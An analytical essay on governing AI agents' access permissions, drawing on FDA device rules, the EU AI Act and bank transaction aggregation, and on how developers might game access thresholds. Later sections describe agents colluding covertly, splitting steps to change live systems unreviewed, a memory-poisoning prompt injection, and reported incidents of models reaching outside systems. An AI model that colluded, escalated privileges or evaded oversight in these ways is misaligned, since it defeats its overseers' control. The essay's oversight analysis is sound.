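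The manufacturer itself decides whether a change requires a new 510(k). If it concludes that no submission is due, it must document the change, and an FDA investigator can ask to see the records. When it does submit a new 510(k), it should also describe earlier changes that were too small to need one, if they concern matters that a first 510(k) would have covered. The FDA can then assess the device in its current form. The manufacturer can't legally sell a device with changes that require a new 510(k) until the FDA clears it.

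A medical device manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) notification to the FDA if its risk assessment shows that a change could significantly affect safety, even if the device passes all its routine tests. Under the same principle, an AI developer couldn't skip a review of a model's merge rights just because the model's capability scores hadn't changed.

The FDA also treats some expansions of a device's use differently from restrictions. A manufacturer that relabels a single-use device as reusable will probably need a new 510(k). It probably won't need one to relabel a reusable device as single-use, because the earlier assessment of repeated use already covered the risks of using it once. An AI developer could similarly let staff remove an agent's permissions without a review, which would make it easier to clear out old ones. But it shouldn't copy the device rules completely. A manufacturer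 will probably also need a new 510(k) for a change intended to significantly improve a device's safety, and a similar rule for agents could delay an urgent restriction.

Each new clearance resets the baseline for cumulative comparison, as each review does in the table above, so a series of clearances for modest changes can take a device far from the design that the FDA first assessed. Between clearances, much depends on the manufacturer's judgement. The FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers have sometimes interpreted words such as "major" and "significant" differently.

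This precedent shows that a regulator can apply a cumulative rule across a large industry, but it is much weaker evidence that the rule prevents drift. The guidance describes what manufacturers should do. It doesn't show how far devices have changed from the versions first assessed, or how often manufacturers have failed to submit when they should have.

A device's operating conditions can also drift from those under which it was assessed, even if no one changes the device. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider updates it to be more accurate for elderly patients, as its approved plan allows. The alarm system now receives scores that differ from those in its validation tests, so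 it may perform worse. A reviewer who compared only the alarm system with its baseline would find no change. Similarly, an agent's list of permissions could stay the same while the systems it can reach become more powerful.

### Changes approved in advance

A developer can avoid some repeated reviews by getting approval for several changes at once. The FDA allows this through a *predetermined change control plan*, which it covers in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Such a plan lets a manufacturer update the AI software in a device after clearance or approval without a new application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Changes outside the plan can still require one. The plan should describe the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and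 implement them, and their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

The developer in the six-grant example could ask for one review covering the first three grants before making any of them. The assessors would examine the agent as though it already had 7 points of access. They might approve the plan on condition that test branches stay separate from the main code and that automated builds run on isolated machines. The team could then make each grant as needed. Merging code would fall outside the plan and require its own review. Failure to meet one of the conditions would also require a review.

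The main danger is a vague plan. A plan that allows "tools needed for software development" arguably covers all six grants, which gives the developer approval for a system that nobody has properly examined. A plan should therefore list the permissions and the systems they apply to, and it should expire when the developer replaces the model.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market. A later change is a *substantial modification* if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another conformity assessment. If a different company made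 the change, that company takes on the provider's duties.

In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) interpret this as a test of identity. A system legally remains the same system if it changes within the limits of its original assessment, but the assessment no longer applies if it changes beyond them.

Giving a system more permissions could well count as a substantial modification. Schnurr recommends that official guidance list the types of change that may alter a system's risks, including new external tools, weaker safeguards and different arrangements for human oversight. Letting an agent act without approval would fit the last of these. But the boundary is unclear. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company uses software to rank job applicants and lowers the score needed to reach the shortlist through a settings page that the vendor provides. This may change the risks even though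 nobody has touched the code or the training data, and Schnurr leaves open whether it is a substantial modification.

In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on the rule. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the deadline to comply is now December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and August 2, 2028 for those covered by product-safety law.

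The Act defines a substantial modification as "a change" and, unlike the FDA's guidance, doesn't mention the cumulative effect of several changes. Comparing each new version with the original assessment should largely account for that effect, but a provider could argue that no single change was substantial. The provider also has some control over the baseline. As Schnurr points out, it can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, and a broader one leaves fewer later changes unforeseen.

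General-purpose AI systems usually have no conformity assessment, so the rule gives them no baseline. A comparable rule for a developer's internal agents would first have to require a record of what each agent could do and what access it had when someone last assessed its risks.

### Permissions that expire or last for one task

Access also grows because people forget to withdraw permissions. Under an expiry rule, each permission lapses on a set date unless its owner renews it. The approaching date prompts the owner to review whether the agent still needs the permission. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, notes that companies already have tools that issue time-limited credentials after a person or an automated process approves them.

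Suppose the agent in the example again receives one grant a month, but each lapses after three months. After the sixth grant, its total would be 8.5 points, 4 from its original score and 4.5 from its three most recent permissions, which is below the threshold. But the three less dangerous grants would have expired, and the remaining three would let it merge code, launch training jobs and read evaluation results, the combination reviewers should look for first.

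Owners can also start renewing permissions out of habit, and if they renew everything, the total still reaches 11.5. An owner usually considers whether the agent needs a permission, but the agent may well need one that makes its overall access too dangerous. Expiry therefore works better for removing unused permissions than as a substitute for reviewing the total.

Permissions can also last for only one task. Noyan tested a system that decides an agent's permissions again for each new task. Each department has a fixed limit on the permissions its agents can get. A small language model then reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task requires. Finally, a set of rules forbids certain combinations of permissions.

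Noyan trained the model on 500 office tasks at a fictional company with six departments and 15 types of permission, then tested it on another 100. He measured how much unnecessary exposure the system removed compared with granting every permission, giving more weight to riskier permissions. The departments' ceilings, which limit permissions by role, removed 27.9% on their own. Adding the model, which decides by task, raised this to 84.4%.

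But the 84.4% includes cases where the system removed permissions that agents needed. It denied at least one necessary permission in about a fifth of the tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a system fit for use should make this mistake in fewer than 10% of tasks and keep its precision, the share of granted permissions that are necessary, at 0.90 or above. Neither his model nor a larger commercial one met both conditions at any setting. People might respond to so many blocked tasks by raising the ceilings or bypassing the system.

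An attacker who can alter the task description may also get the model to grant more access than the real task requires. The rules against combinations added no measurable benefit when the model was working. When Noyan bypassed the model, the rules reduced exposure in three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

The Frontier Model Forum considers it promising to grant permissions for one task and revoke them immediately afterwards, but lists this as an open research problem. It notes that the approach is awkward for recurring work, such as updating a calendar every day. Many coding agents do recurring work too. Even if each task got only the permissions it needed, permission creep could continue if managers gradually raised the limit on what any task can get. Those increases would still need a cumulative rule.

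### Delay, routine approvals and graded review

Developers can object that frequent reviews would slow useful work for little benefit. An engineer who has to wait a week before an agent can read a document may do the job by hand or find a way around the rule. Device regulation shows how strongly companies can resist. According to the law firm Sidley (2017), the FDA issued new guidance on device changes in 2011, and manufacturers claimed it would greatly increase the number of submissions. Congress passed a law in 2012 withdrawing it. The guidance never had a proper trial, so this isn't good evidence of how much of a burden it would have been. But a rule that companies consider excessive may be withdrawn before it can improve safety.

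Frequent reviews can also become routine approvals. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users may click through requests for confirmation, which creates an illusion of oversight. Ferrario and Hatherley similarly argue that notifying users of every update to an AI system makes the important updates harder to notice. They propose informing people only about changes above a threshold, with different information for different users.

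The usual approach is to match the review to the size of the change. Medical-device manufacturers record minor changes in their own files, make planned ones under an approved plan, and go back to the FDA for significant ones. Official EU guidance on product rules lets manufacturers reuse old tests for any part of a product that a modification doesn't affect. An AI developer could likewise spend a few minutes logging a new permission to read ordinary documents, and reserve a full assessment for permission to merge code.

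The developer would need a quick way to sort requests. Schnurr describes draft guidance from the Commission that could serve as a model. The guidance covers the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, and distinguishes routine software updates from substantial modifications partly by whether a change creates new ways to attack a product or alters the likelihood or impact of known risks. Under a similar test, permission to merge code into training software would clearly need a closer look, while permission to read a style guide probably wouldn't.

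Graded review answers the objection about delay well. Under the cumulative rule with its added condition, the first and third grants in the example would need only a log entry, which would leave reviewers more time for the other four. It does less to solve the problem of routine approvals, because somebody has to judge the size of a change before the review, and the team that wants the permission has a reason to call the change minor. Someone outside the team should therefore make that judgment and later check a sample of the minor changes.

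Device manufacturers have the same incentive to call a change minor, but they know the FDA can inspect their records and that selling a significantly changed device without clearance is illegal. None of the laws described earlier requires an AI developer to get clearance before widening an internal agent's permissions. If a team scores merge rights at 0.5 points instead of 1.5, the cumulative total will also be too low, and there may be nobody outside the company who can correct it.

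## Staying below an access threshold by relabelling or dividing access

When an obligation applies only if both capability and access reach their thresholds, a developer can avoid it by keeping either one below, and will tend to choose whichever is easier. This gives a team a reason to score merge rights at 0.5 points instead of 1.5, though a team that does so may just have misjudged them.

Suppose a model is above the capability threshold and the agent built on it is about to cross the access threshold. The developer could use a weaker model, but it would lose the benefit of the stronger one. It could understate what the model can do, but if the model is on sale, outsiders can test it. It could restrict the agent's access, which would reduce productivity somewhat but make the agent safer, as the rule intends. Or it could leave the agent's access unchanged but describe it differently. That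 would take almost no effort, and outsiders can rarely check the description.

If the capability condition is vaguer than the access condition, the pressure is to game the capability condition instead. Nobody has to plan this. An engineer who wants a permission quickly may choose the category that needs no review, and a manager with a deadline may not question it. Motives are hard to establish from outside, so it's more useful to check whether the agent's access is as low as the developer's records suggest.

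### Describing the same access differently

A developer can call an agent's work a pilot or research long after other teams have come to depend on it. For example, a company might let an agent merge training code as a three-month pilot, and a year later ten teams might be using it while the company still calls it a pilot. Pilots are also a normal part of good practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that tests before deployment had missed, so the company paused access to it. To tell a real pilot from production use, an assessor can ask whether the pilot has an end date and what would stop working if the company switched the agent off.

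Labels of this kind have caused disputes over public releases. In March 2025, Google announced an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro (Kavukcuoglu, 2025). Four days later, it began offering the model to all users of the free Gemini app, according to 9to5Google. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google still hadn't published a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, despite having promised this kind of disclosure. Google then published a six-page card and told Fortune that a more detailed report would follow when the final version was fully available. It denied breaking its commitments. The dispute was about documentation rather than access, but it shows that a developer can release a product to the general public while still treating it as unfinished.

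The label that helps a developer depends on the rule, so a rule that only banned the word "pilot" would achieve little. Under Anthropic's reporting clause on "large-scale, fully autonomous research", for example, a developer would gain by calling the work engineering support instead of research.

An agent's access can also be mislabelled as supervised. Suppose one engineer approves 240 code changes in an eight-hour day, and the company records the agent as supervised. The engineer has an average of two minutes for each change, which is rarely enough to find a well-hidden flaw. A high approval rate doesn't prove that the review is weak, because the agent may write good code. A better test is to plant flawed changes and count how many the engineer catches. If most of the flawed changes are approved, the agent has nearly as much access as one that merges code without approval.

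A rule that counts only permanent permissions will miss temporary ones, even if they are renewed for months. If a developer grants an agent merge rights for two weeks and renews them 12 times, the agent has them for half a year. One or two renewals may just mean that a job took longer than expected, so an assessor should look at how long the agent has held the permission in total and whether all the renewals were for one job with a foreseeable end.

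An agent can also act through a person or another program. If it lacks permission to launch training jobs, it can write the command and ask an engineer to paste it into a terminal, or it can edit a settings file that a scheduled program reads every night before starting a job. Much ordinary software works this way, and an engineer who understands the command and sometimes refuses to run it is a real safeguard. The arrangement avoids the access threshold if the agent is recorded as unable to launch jobs but neither the engineer nor the program would stop a harmful one.

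### Dividing access among agents, accounts and contractors

The six grants in the earlier example took one agent from 4 points to 11.5, past the threshold of 10. If the developer instead divides them among three agents that each start at 4, each agent gets one grant worth 1 point and one worth 1.5, and ends at 6.5. None of them reaches the threshold, but together they can do everything the single agent could. The developer could get the same result by giving one agent three accounts, or by hiring a contractor whose agent launches the training jobs, so that this permission never appears in the developer's own records.

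Developers often have good reasons to use several agents, since specialised ones may be cheaper or more reliable. But dividing access among them has little effect on what the system can do if a single agent or instruction can set off the whole sequence without an independent check, as when one managing agent directs the other three and they always comply.

AI companies already face a similar problem with their customers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that attackers might break a campaign into small steps that each look low-risk. OpenAI considers this risk under-studied. It concluded that serious cyber risk is best assessed by looking at whole operations instead of single actions, and it tracks each account's total risk over time. A developer that adds up its customers' actions could do the same with its own agents' permissions.

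### Rewriting the threshold

A developer can also stay below the threshold by changing the rule instead of its agents' access. For instance, it might define "extensive access" as credentials for any training system, then change "any" to "most" when an agent is about to qualify. But developers also have good reasons to revise thresholds that they wrote before they understood the risk. To tell gaming from legitimate revision, an assessor would need to know whether a system was close to the old threshold when the developer changed it, and whether the developer disclosed how that system would have been classified under the old wording.

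Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July 2026. In the July version, it clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI progress was steady or slowing overall, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic disclosed the change in its changelog and gave a reason for what could look like an attempt to avoid the threshold. It wrote that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, and that this had proved hard to define in practice.

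The nearest evidence on how openly developers make such changes comes from a study of their safety frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of frameworks from twelve developers and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, which came from seven of them. Zhu traced each commitment from the older version to the newer one and noted any additions, for a total of 710 entries. A change counted as material if it altered at least one of these:

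- the commitment's scope
- its threshold or trigger
- who has to act
- how strongly the wording binds the developer
- what the developer must disclose
- what follows from a given result

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement, would learn what had changed and in which direction. A Claude model helped with the first round of coding. Zhu checked 244 entries individually, ran the coding three more times, and re-examined the 249 entries where any of those runs disagreed with the existing codes.

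Developers had published an account for eight of the 12 pairs. The other four were all from xAI. In the eight pairs, Zhu found 392 material changes:

| What a reader of the developer's account would learn | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only that something of this kind had changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's headline figure of 64% for "silent" changes combines the last two rows. This is reasonable, because readers can't tell whether a developer loosened a particular rule without knowing the direction of the change. But the figure doesn't mean that developers left 64% of changes out of their accounts altogether.

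Across all 12 pairs, developers weakened, removed or relocated a commitment in 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%). Where they published an account of the changes, they failed to clearly announce 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. They did not mention 33% of the weakenings and 30% of the strengthenings at all. Developers therefore seem to mention weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but more vaguely.

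Changes to triggers and thresholds follow a similar pattern. Developers did not clearly announce 60% of them, but omitted only 18% from their announcements entirely. For example, Google DeepMind had described one threshold as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". It changed this to acceleration from "historical rates", which removed the only number. It announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

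Zhu also found that Meta had replaced its framework with a different text under the same version number. The new text no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable existing ones. It also changed the term "internal deployment" to "closed deployment". This renaming would be evidence of avoidance only if it changed what the rule covers, and Zhu judged that it made no material difference.

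One important weakness of the study is that no person besides Zhu coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample, their agreement with Zhu on how clearly developers had announced changes was about 0.6, below the common minimum of 0.667 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were over whether an announcement was clear or partial. They had less effect on the overall result, since the models coded 52% and 55% of the sample as lacking a clear announcement, compared with Zhu's 58%.

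The study also can't show why developers made the changes or whether they behaved differently afterwards. It gives no example of a developer loosening an access threshold, because the definition in Anthropic's policy hasn't changed since it first appeared. But it suggests a developer could loosen one without most readers noticing.

California requires large developers to publish a materially modified framework within 30 days, with a justification. The EU code requires a changelog that explains how and why a framework changed. Zhu argues that a general explanation can satisfy both requirements without identifying each change, and proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy would show every edit, though readers would have to work out which ones matter. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for most of its recent revisions, but not for version 3.0,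 which introduced the access threshold. Anthropic did not clearly announce 58 of the 86 material changes in that version.

### The nearest documented case

There seems to be no public record of a developer relabelling or splitting an agent's access to avoid a safety obligation. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because outsiders can rarely see how a company classifies its agents' permissions. Few obligations depend on those permissions anyway. Anthropic has the clearest access threshold and already considers it crossed, so it has little reason to understate its agents' access.

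The closest case concerns capability rather than access. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied breaking its framework or the law.

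OpenAI defended itself in the system card by saying that its framework was ambiguously worded. It said it had meant to require the safeguards for internal use only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous enough to meet this condition. On this reading, the rule has the same structure as a conjunctive trigger, with autonomy in place of access.

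The second condition, long-range autonomy, was also harder to measure. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or threshold for it and relied on substitutes. It treated the model as having High cyber capability because it couldn't rule this out, but treated the autonomy condition as unmet because it lacked evidence that the model had reached the necessary level. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cyber capability, it might have had to apply the safeguards.

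Some evidence in the system card pointed towards greater autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the model's results in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it continue to make progress over tens of hours of analysis. Neither finding shows that the model had crossed a threshold, especially since OpenAI hadn't defined one, but they make it harder to treat the condition as clearly unmet.

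Under this interpretation, OpenAI's framework did not require the report on safeguards that it would otherwise have required for internal use. OpenAI was already monitoring internal use of its coding models, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for such a report.

None of this proves that OpenAI reinterpreted its framework to avoid the requirement. Documents from before it tested the model could show whether it had always intended the second condition. OpenAI gave its public explanation only when it released the model. Nolan quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, who didn't find the original wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation. In July, Fortune (2026) reported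 that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented these safeguards.

### When dividing access is a safeguard

Security engineers could object that a rule against dividing access would discourage a precaution they recommend. Many businesses don't let the same employee place an order and approve the payment. Similarly, an agent that can write code but not merge it can't insert a flaw on its own, and an attacker who takes over one agent gets only that agent's permissions. If the access of every agent were always added together, dividing it wouldn't lower a developer's total, and the developer might as well give all six permissions to one agent.

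Adding up the access of all agents would also make the access condition almost useless at a large developer. Its agents can probably reach nearly all its important systems between them, so the total would always be above the threshold, whether or not the company confines its agents carefully.

Anthropic itself recommends compartmentalisation, restrictions and code review to prevent models from having too many opportunities for sabotage. This recommendation is for the whole industry and does not appear in the summary of Anthropic's own plans. Anthropic says in the policy only that a strong argument will "likely" include some combination of such measures. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thinks the list would probably be strong as a set of requirements, but finds it hard to tell whether it means anything as an expectation.

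The objection is right that divided access isn't suspicious in itself, but that doesn't mean it should excuse a developer from making an alignment argument. In Anthropic's policy, compartmentalisation is part of that argument. The developer accepts that the threshold applies, then explains how separating its agents makes sabotage harder, and a reviewer can examine the explanation. If the developer instead uses the division to stay below the threshold, it relies on the same claim but doesn't have to defend it.

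That claim needs examination because separate agents may not act independently. Three copies of one model could share a blind spot, so the copy that reviews code might miss the same flaw as the copy that wrote it. Agents may also find ways to communicate. Fortune (2026) reported in August that, according to OpenAI staff, models in a recent security incident had worked together through messaging boards without human involvement. Separate accounts would do little to stop agents that could coordinate this way.

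If compartmentalisation is treated as part of the argument, careful developers have to write an argument even if their agents are well separated. This should take only modest effort if, as in Anthropic's policy, the argument can start out simple. A rule could also let agents count separately once someone has tested that they are independent.

### Alternatives to a fixed access threshold

A developer has less to gain from understating access if access doesn't determine whether it must make a safety argument. The trigger could depend on capability alone, or scrutiny could rise with both capability and access on a graded scale, as Sharkey and colleagues propose.

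The figures in this example are invented, and the model is above the capability threshold throughout. A full alignment argument takes 40 weeks of staff time. For this model, the graded scale requires four weeks of work for each point of access.

| Access in the developer's records | Conjunctive trigger | Capability-only trigger | Graded scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0 weeks | 40 weeks | 16 weeks |
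| 9.5 points | 0 weeks | 40 weeks | 38 weeks |
| 10 points | 40 weeks | 40 weeks | 40 weeks |
| 11.5 points | 40 weeks | 40 weeks | 46 weeks |

Under the conjunctive trigger, a developer that lowers its recorded access from 10 points to 9.5 saves all 40 weeks. Under the graded scale, it saves two weeks, which is too little to be worth a dispute with a reviewer. But recording 11.5 points as 4 would still save 30 weeks under the graded scale. The graded scale therefore removes most of the reward for staying just below the threshold, but it still depends on accurate records of access.

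With the capability-only trigger, the developer in this example gains nothing by understating access. The main drawback is that the developer must write a full argument even for a model on an isolated machine. Anthropic suggests reducing this burden by letting a single analysis cover a broad category of models. In practice, an argument for a confined model should also be shorter, so developers would still have a reason to restrict access, and some reason to understate it.

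OpenAI's experience gives an idea of the burden a strict capability-only trigger can impose. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached this level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger controls, which took "substantial engineering work", according to Fortune. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing.

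eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, as well. Not all of this cost came from the trigger, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which an unreleased model had reached outside systems during testing. But a developer that expects costs on this scale has a strong reason to conclude that its model is just below the capability threshold. Removing the access condition would therefore move some of the pressure to capability, where developers can also dispute test results and rewrite definitions.

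The graded scale is harder to enforce, because someone has to judge whether the developer did enough work for the level of risk. thezvi similarly criticizes Anthropic's reliance on "strong" arguments, since Anthropic presumably decides whether its own argument is strong. He adds that even people who trust Anthropic to do this may not trust its competitors. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different standards for a good risk assessment. It thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must provide an argument and whether each argument is adequate.

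Using both capability and access seems better than using either alone. A developer would have to make a safety argument if its model were capable enough, and the argument would need more detail if the model had more access. For a capable model on an isolated machine, a short document that lists its permissions and explains what keeps it confined would be enough. A developer could still understate access to shorten the argument, but it would have to do so in writing, where a reviewer could challenge it.

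## Adding up access across agents and ruling out artificial splits

Someone has to measure access, whether it determines if a developer must write an alignment argument or only how detailed that argument must be. This is harder when a developer runs many agents at once. An aggregation rule has to define what counts as one unit, which could be an agent, an account, a model, a team or the whole company, and how to combine the access of everything inside that unit. If either part of the rule is wrong, a developer can stay below the threshold by dividing access.

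### What counts as one unit

Access is easiest to check one agent at a time, because an assessor only has to read one list of permissions. This check is also the easiest to get around, since a developer can always add another agent. Checking by account is no better, because an agent can use several accounts or share one with other agents.

Adding up access by model combines all agents that run the same weights. This makes sense if the worry is that copies of a model will make the same mistakes. But it would count a coding agent with an agent that books meeting rooms, and it would leave out an agent that runs on another model and takes orders from the coding agent. Counting by team matches the way companies assign responsibility, but managers can redraw teams, and the agents that write, approve and release code may belong to three different teams. Counting by company is the hardest to get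 around, but a large developer's total would always be above the threshold.

Sharkey and colleagues choose the AI system as their unit instead of the model, partly because they expect models to have different capabilities when the outputs of some feed into others than when they work alone. The choice of unit therefore affects both the capability and access halves of a conjunctive trigger. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes research in which teams of agents that shared information through messages exploited previously undiscovered software flaws. A developer that measures access for a team of agents but capability for a single model may underestimate what the team could do with that access.

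### Three ways of combining scores

In this example, the point values are again invented and the access threshold is 10. Three agents run the same model, and each has 4 points of access. Two of each agent's points come from permission to read the company's code, which all three agents have. The other two come from a permission that only that agent has.

| Method | Calculation | Result | Threshold reached? |
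|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single score | 4 | 4 | No |
| Total, counting the shared permission once | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 | 8 | No |
| Plain sum | 4 + 4 + 4 | 12 | Yes |

The results always come in this order. Let Pᵢ be the set of permissions that agent *i* holds, and let w(P) be the points for a set of permissions, with none worth less than zero. Then:

**max w(Pᵢ) ≤ w(P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ P₃) ≤ w(P₁) + w(P₂) + w(P₃)**

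Using the largest single score is suitable only for agents that really are separate, because that score falls whenever a developer divides access among agents. One agent with ten different permissions worth 2 points each scores 20, but if ten agents have one of those permissions each, the largest score is 2.

The plain sum has the opposite fault, because it counts the same access repeatedly. Ten copies of an agent that can only read internal documents, at 1 point each, would reach the threshold even though they can't read anything that one copy couldn't. The number of copies does sometimes matter, since three agents that may each spend $1,000 a day on computing power can together spend $3,000. A rule should add up quantities of that kind, but count permission to read the same file only once.

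Counting each shared permission once gives the same total however the developer divides the permissions. When the six grants in the earlier example were divided among three agents, each agent ended at 6.5 points. If all three started with the same 4 points of access, their scores add up to 19.5, but counting shared permissions once gives 11.5, the same score as a single agent with all six grants. This makes it the best default of the three methods, though it can still miss what matters most.

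### What agents can do together

Suppose the three unshared permissions are to write code, to approve it and to release it. The agent that writes code can't approve it, the one that approves it can't write or release anything, and the one that releases it can release only approved code. The total is still 8, below the threshold, yet together the agents can change a live system without any person being involved. Anyone who read the three lists separately would miss this and see a sensible division of duties.

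Chu's survey calls this kind of problem *semantic privilege escalation*. It occurs when an agent is authorised to make each call in a series of tool calls, but their combined effect goes beyond what anyone meant to authorise. Chu points out that this requires no software flaw, and that access controls that check one call at a time can't detect it.

Chu defines the term for a single agent, but the same reasoning applies when different agents make the calls. Here the calls are writing the code (a₁), approving it (a₂) and releasing it (a₃). If the company never meant its agents to change the live system unaided, together they are an escalation. Dividing the steps among agents also makes the escalation harder to notice, because no agent's log contains all of them.

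If the company deliberately built an automated release process, the combined effect is within the intended scope and isn't escalation in Chu's sense. But the agents still have just as much access, so an access threshold should depend on what they can do together, whether or not anyone intended it.

Chu uses a hypothetical example to show how harm can build up across agents. A customer sends a customer-service agent a receipt containing a hidden instruction to approve that customer's future refunds without checking them, and the agent saves the instruction to its memory. Six weeks later, it approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. The logs of both sessions look routine. If the agent also passes its notes to a billing agent, the billing agent receives the false instruction from a source it trusts. Chu calls such failures "graph properties", meaning they depend on the connections between agents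 and may not show up when someone tests each agent alone.

An assessor can't check every combination of permissions, because forty permissions make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. A more practical method is to list a few serious effects, such as changing a live system or copying a model's weights out of the company, and work backwards to the permissions each one requires. To change the live system in the example, someone must release the code, after someone has written and approved it. For each step, there is an agent that can do it and pass its work to the next, so the agents can change the system jointly. The assessor should also include permissions that the agents could obtain for themselves, since these are part of their reachable capabilities. However, this method will miss any serious effect that isn't on the list.

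It also leaves open whether the approving agent would reject harmful code, which depends partly on how independent it is of the other two.

### Testing whether agents are really separate

Separate names and accounts say little about whether one agent would stop another. An assessor needs to look at what the agents have in common:

- *Weights.* Besides sharing blind spots, copies of one model are likely to fall for the same attacks. Chu cites an experiment in which a manipulated image given to one agent spread to more than a million others as they passed it on. Using different families of models makes this less likely, because an attack that works on one may fail on another.
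- *Memory.* If the writing agent can add notes to a memory that the approving agent reads, it can influence the approval. A shared reference document that neither agent can edit is much less of a concern.
- *Credentials.* If the writing agent can find and use the approving agent's password, it can approve its own code. Their lists of permissions would still look separate.
- *Instructions and supervisors.* Agents that work under a managing agent typically carry out its instructions without checking them independently, according to Chu. If the same managing agent can tell one agent to write code and another to approve it, the approval adds little protection. An engineer who can instruct all three agents can misuse their combined access in the same way.

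These don't all matter equally. If two agents run the same model but do unrelated work and can't reach each other, they have little joint access beyond their separate permissions. Agents that obey the same manager are close to being one agent, even if they run different models.

Checking the messages between agents gives limited assurance. A digital signature proves which agent sent a message, but a compromised agent can sign its messages too. Chu also describes research in which agents coordinated covertly through statements that were all true and looked harmless. One detector that examined the models' internal activity identified familiar forms of collusion perfectly but did much worse on unfamiliar ones. An assessor who finds no sign of collusion therefore has only weak evidence that the agents are independent. There is also little research on coordination between agents. Chu sorted 116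 papers by the parts of an agent system they concern, and only 15 of the resulting 144 classifications were for coordination. There are more classifications than papers because some papers concern several parts. Chu did the sorting alone, so the exact count is uncertain.

The likelihood that agents will fail together is easier to measure. Suppose the releasing agent also checks code before releasing it. An assessor plants 200 flawed changes, and each of the two checking agents misses 20 of them, or 10%. The chance that both miss a flaw is:

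**P(both miss) = P(approver misses) × P(releaser misses, given that the approver missed)**

Suppose an approving agent and a releasing agent each miss 10% of 200 flaws. If their mistakes were independent, about 1% of the flaws, or two, would get past both. But if they both miss the same 15, the releasing agent misses 75% of the flaws that get past the approver, and the second check only reduces the number of undetected flaws from 20 to 15. Each agent's miss rate alone would not reveal this overlap.

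Even unrelated reviewers will miss some of the same flaws, because some flaws are hard for anyone to find. The assessor can repeat the test with a different model as the releasing agent to see how much of the overlap comes from shared weights. But planted flaws mainly test for honest mistakes. Colluding copies of a model could reject every planted flaw they recognised and approve flaws of their own. A good result is therefore more convincing if the agents also run different models and don't share a manager.

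### How banks add up cash transactions

US financial law has long dealt with people who split transactions to stay below a threshold. Banks must file a report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. eCFR's *Aggregation*, the current federal regulation, requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of" the same person and together exceed that amount. All of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution, so a customer can't avoid the report by using two of them.

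The words "by" and "on behalf of" cover different ways of dividing a transaction. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), guidance from the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, describes someone who deposits $5,000 in a personal account and $6,000 in an employer's account on the same day. If the bank knows this, it must file a report, because the same person made both deposits. An AI agent that uses two accounts is in a similar position.

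The guidance also covers different people who act for the same business or owner. Separately incorporated companies are presumed independent, even if they have the same owner, but a bank can conclude otherwise from the facts. Signs that they aren't independent include having the same employees at the same address, or repeatedly paying one another's expenses. In one example, two companies share an owner and an address and continually mix their funds. An employee of one deposits $6,000 and an employee of the other deposits $5,000, so the bank should add the deposits together and report $11,000. It should not add them together if it finds that the companies are independent.

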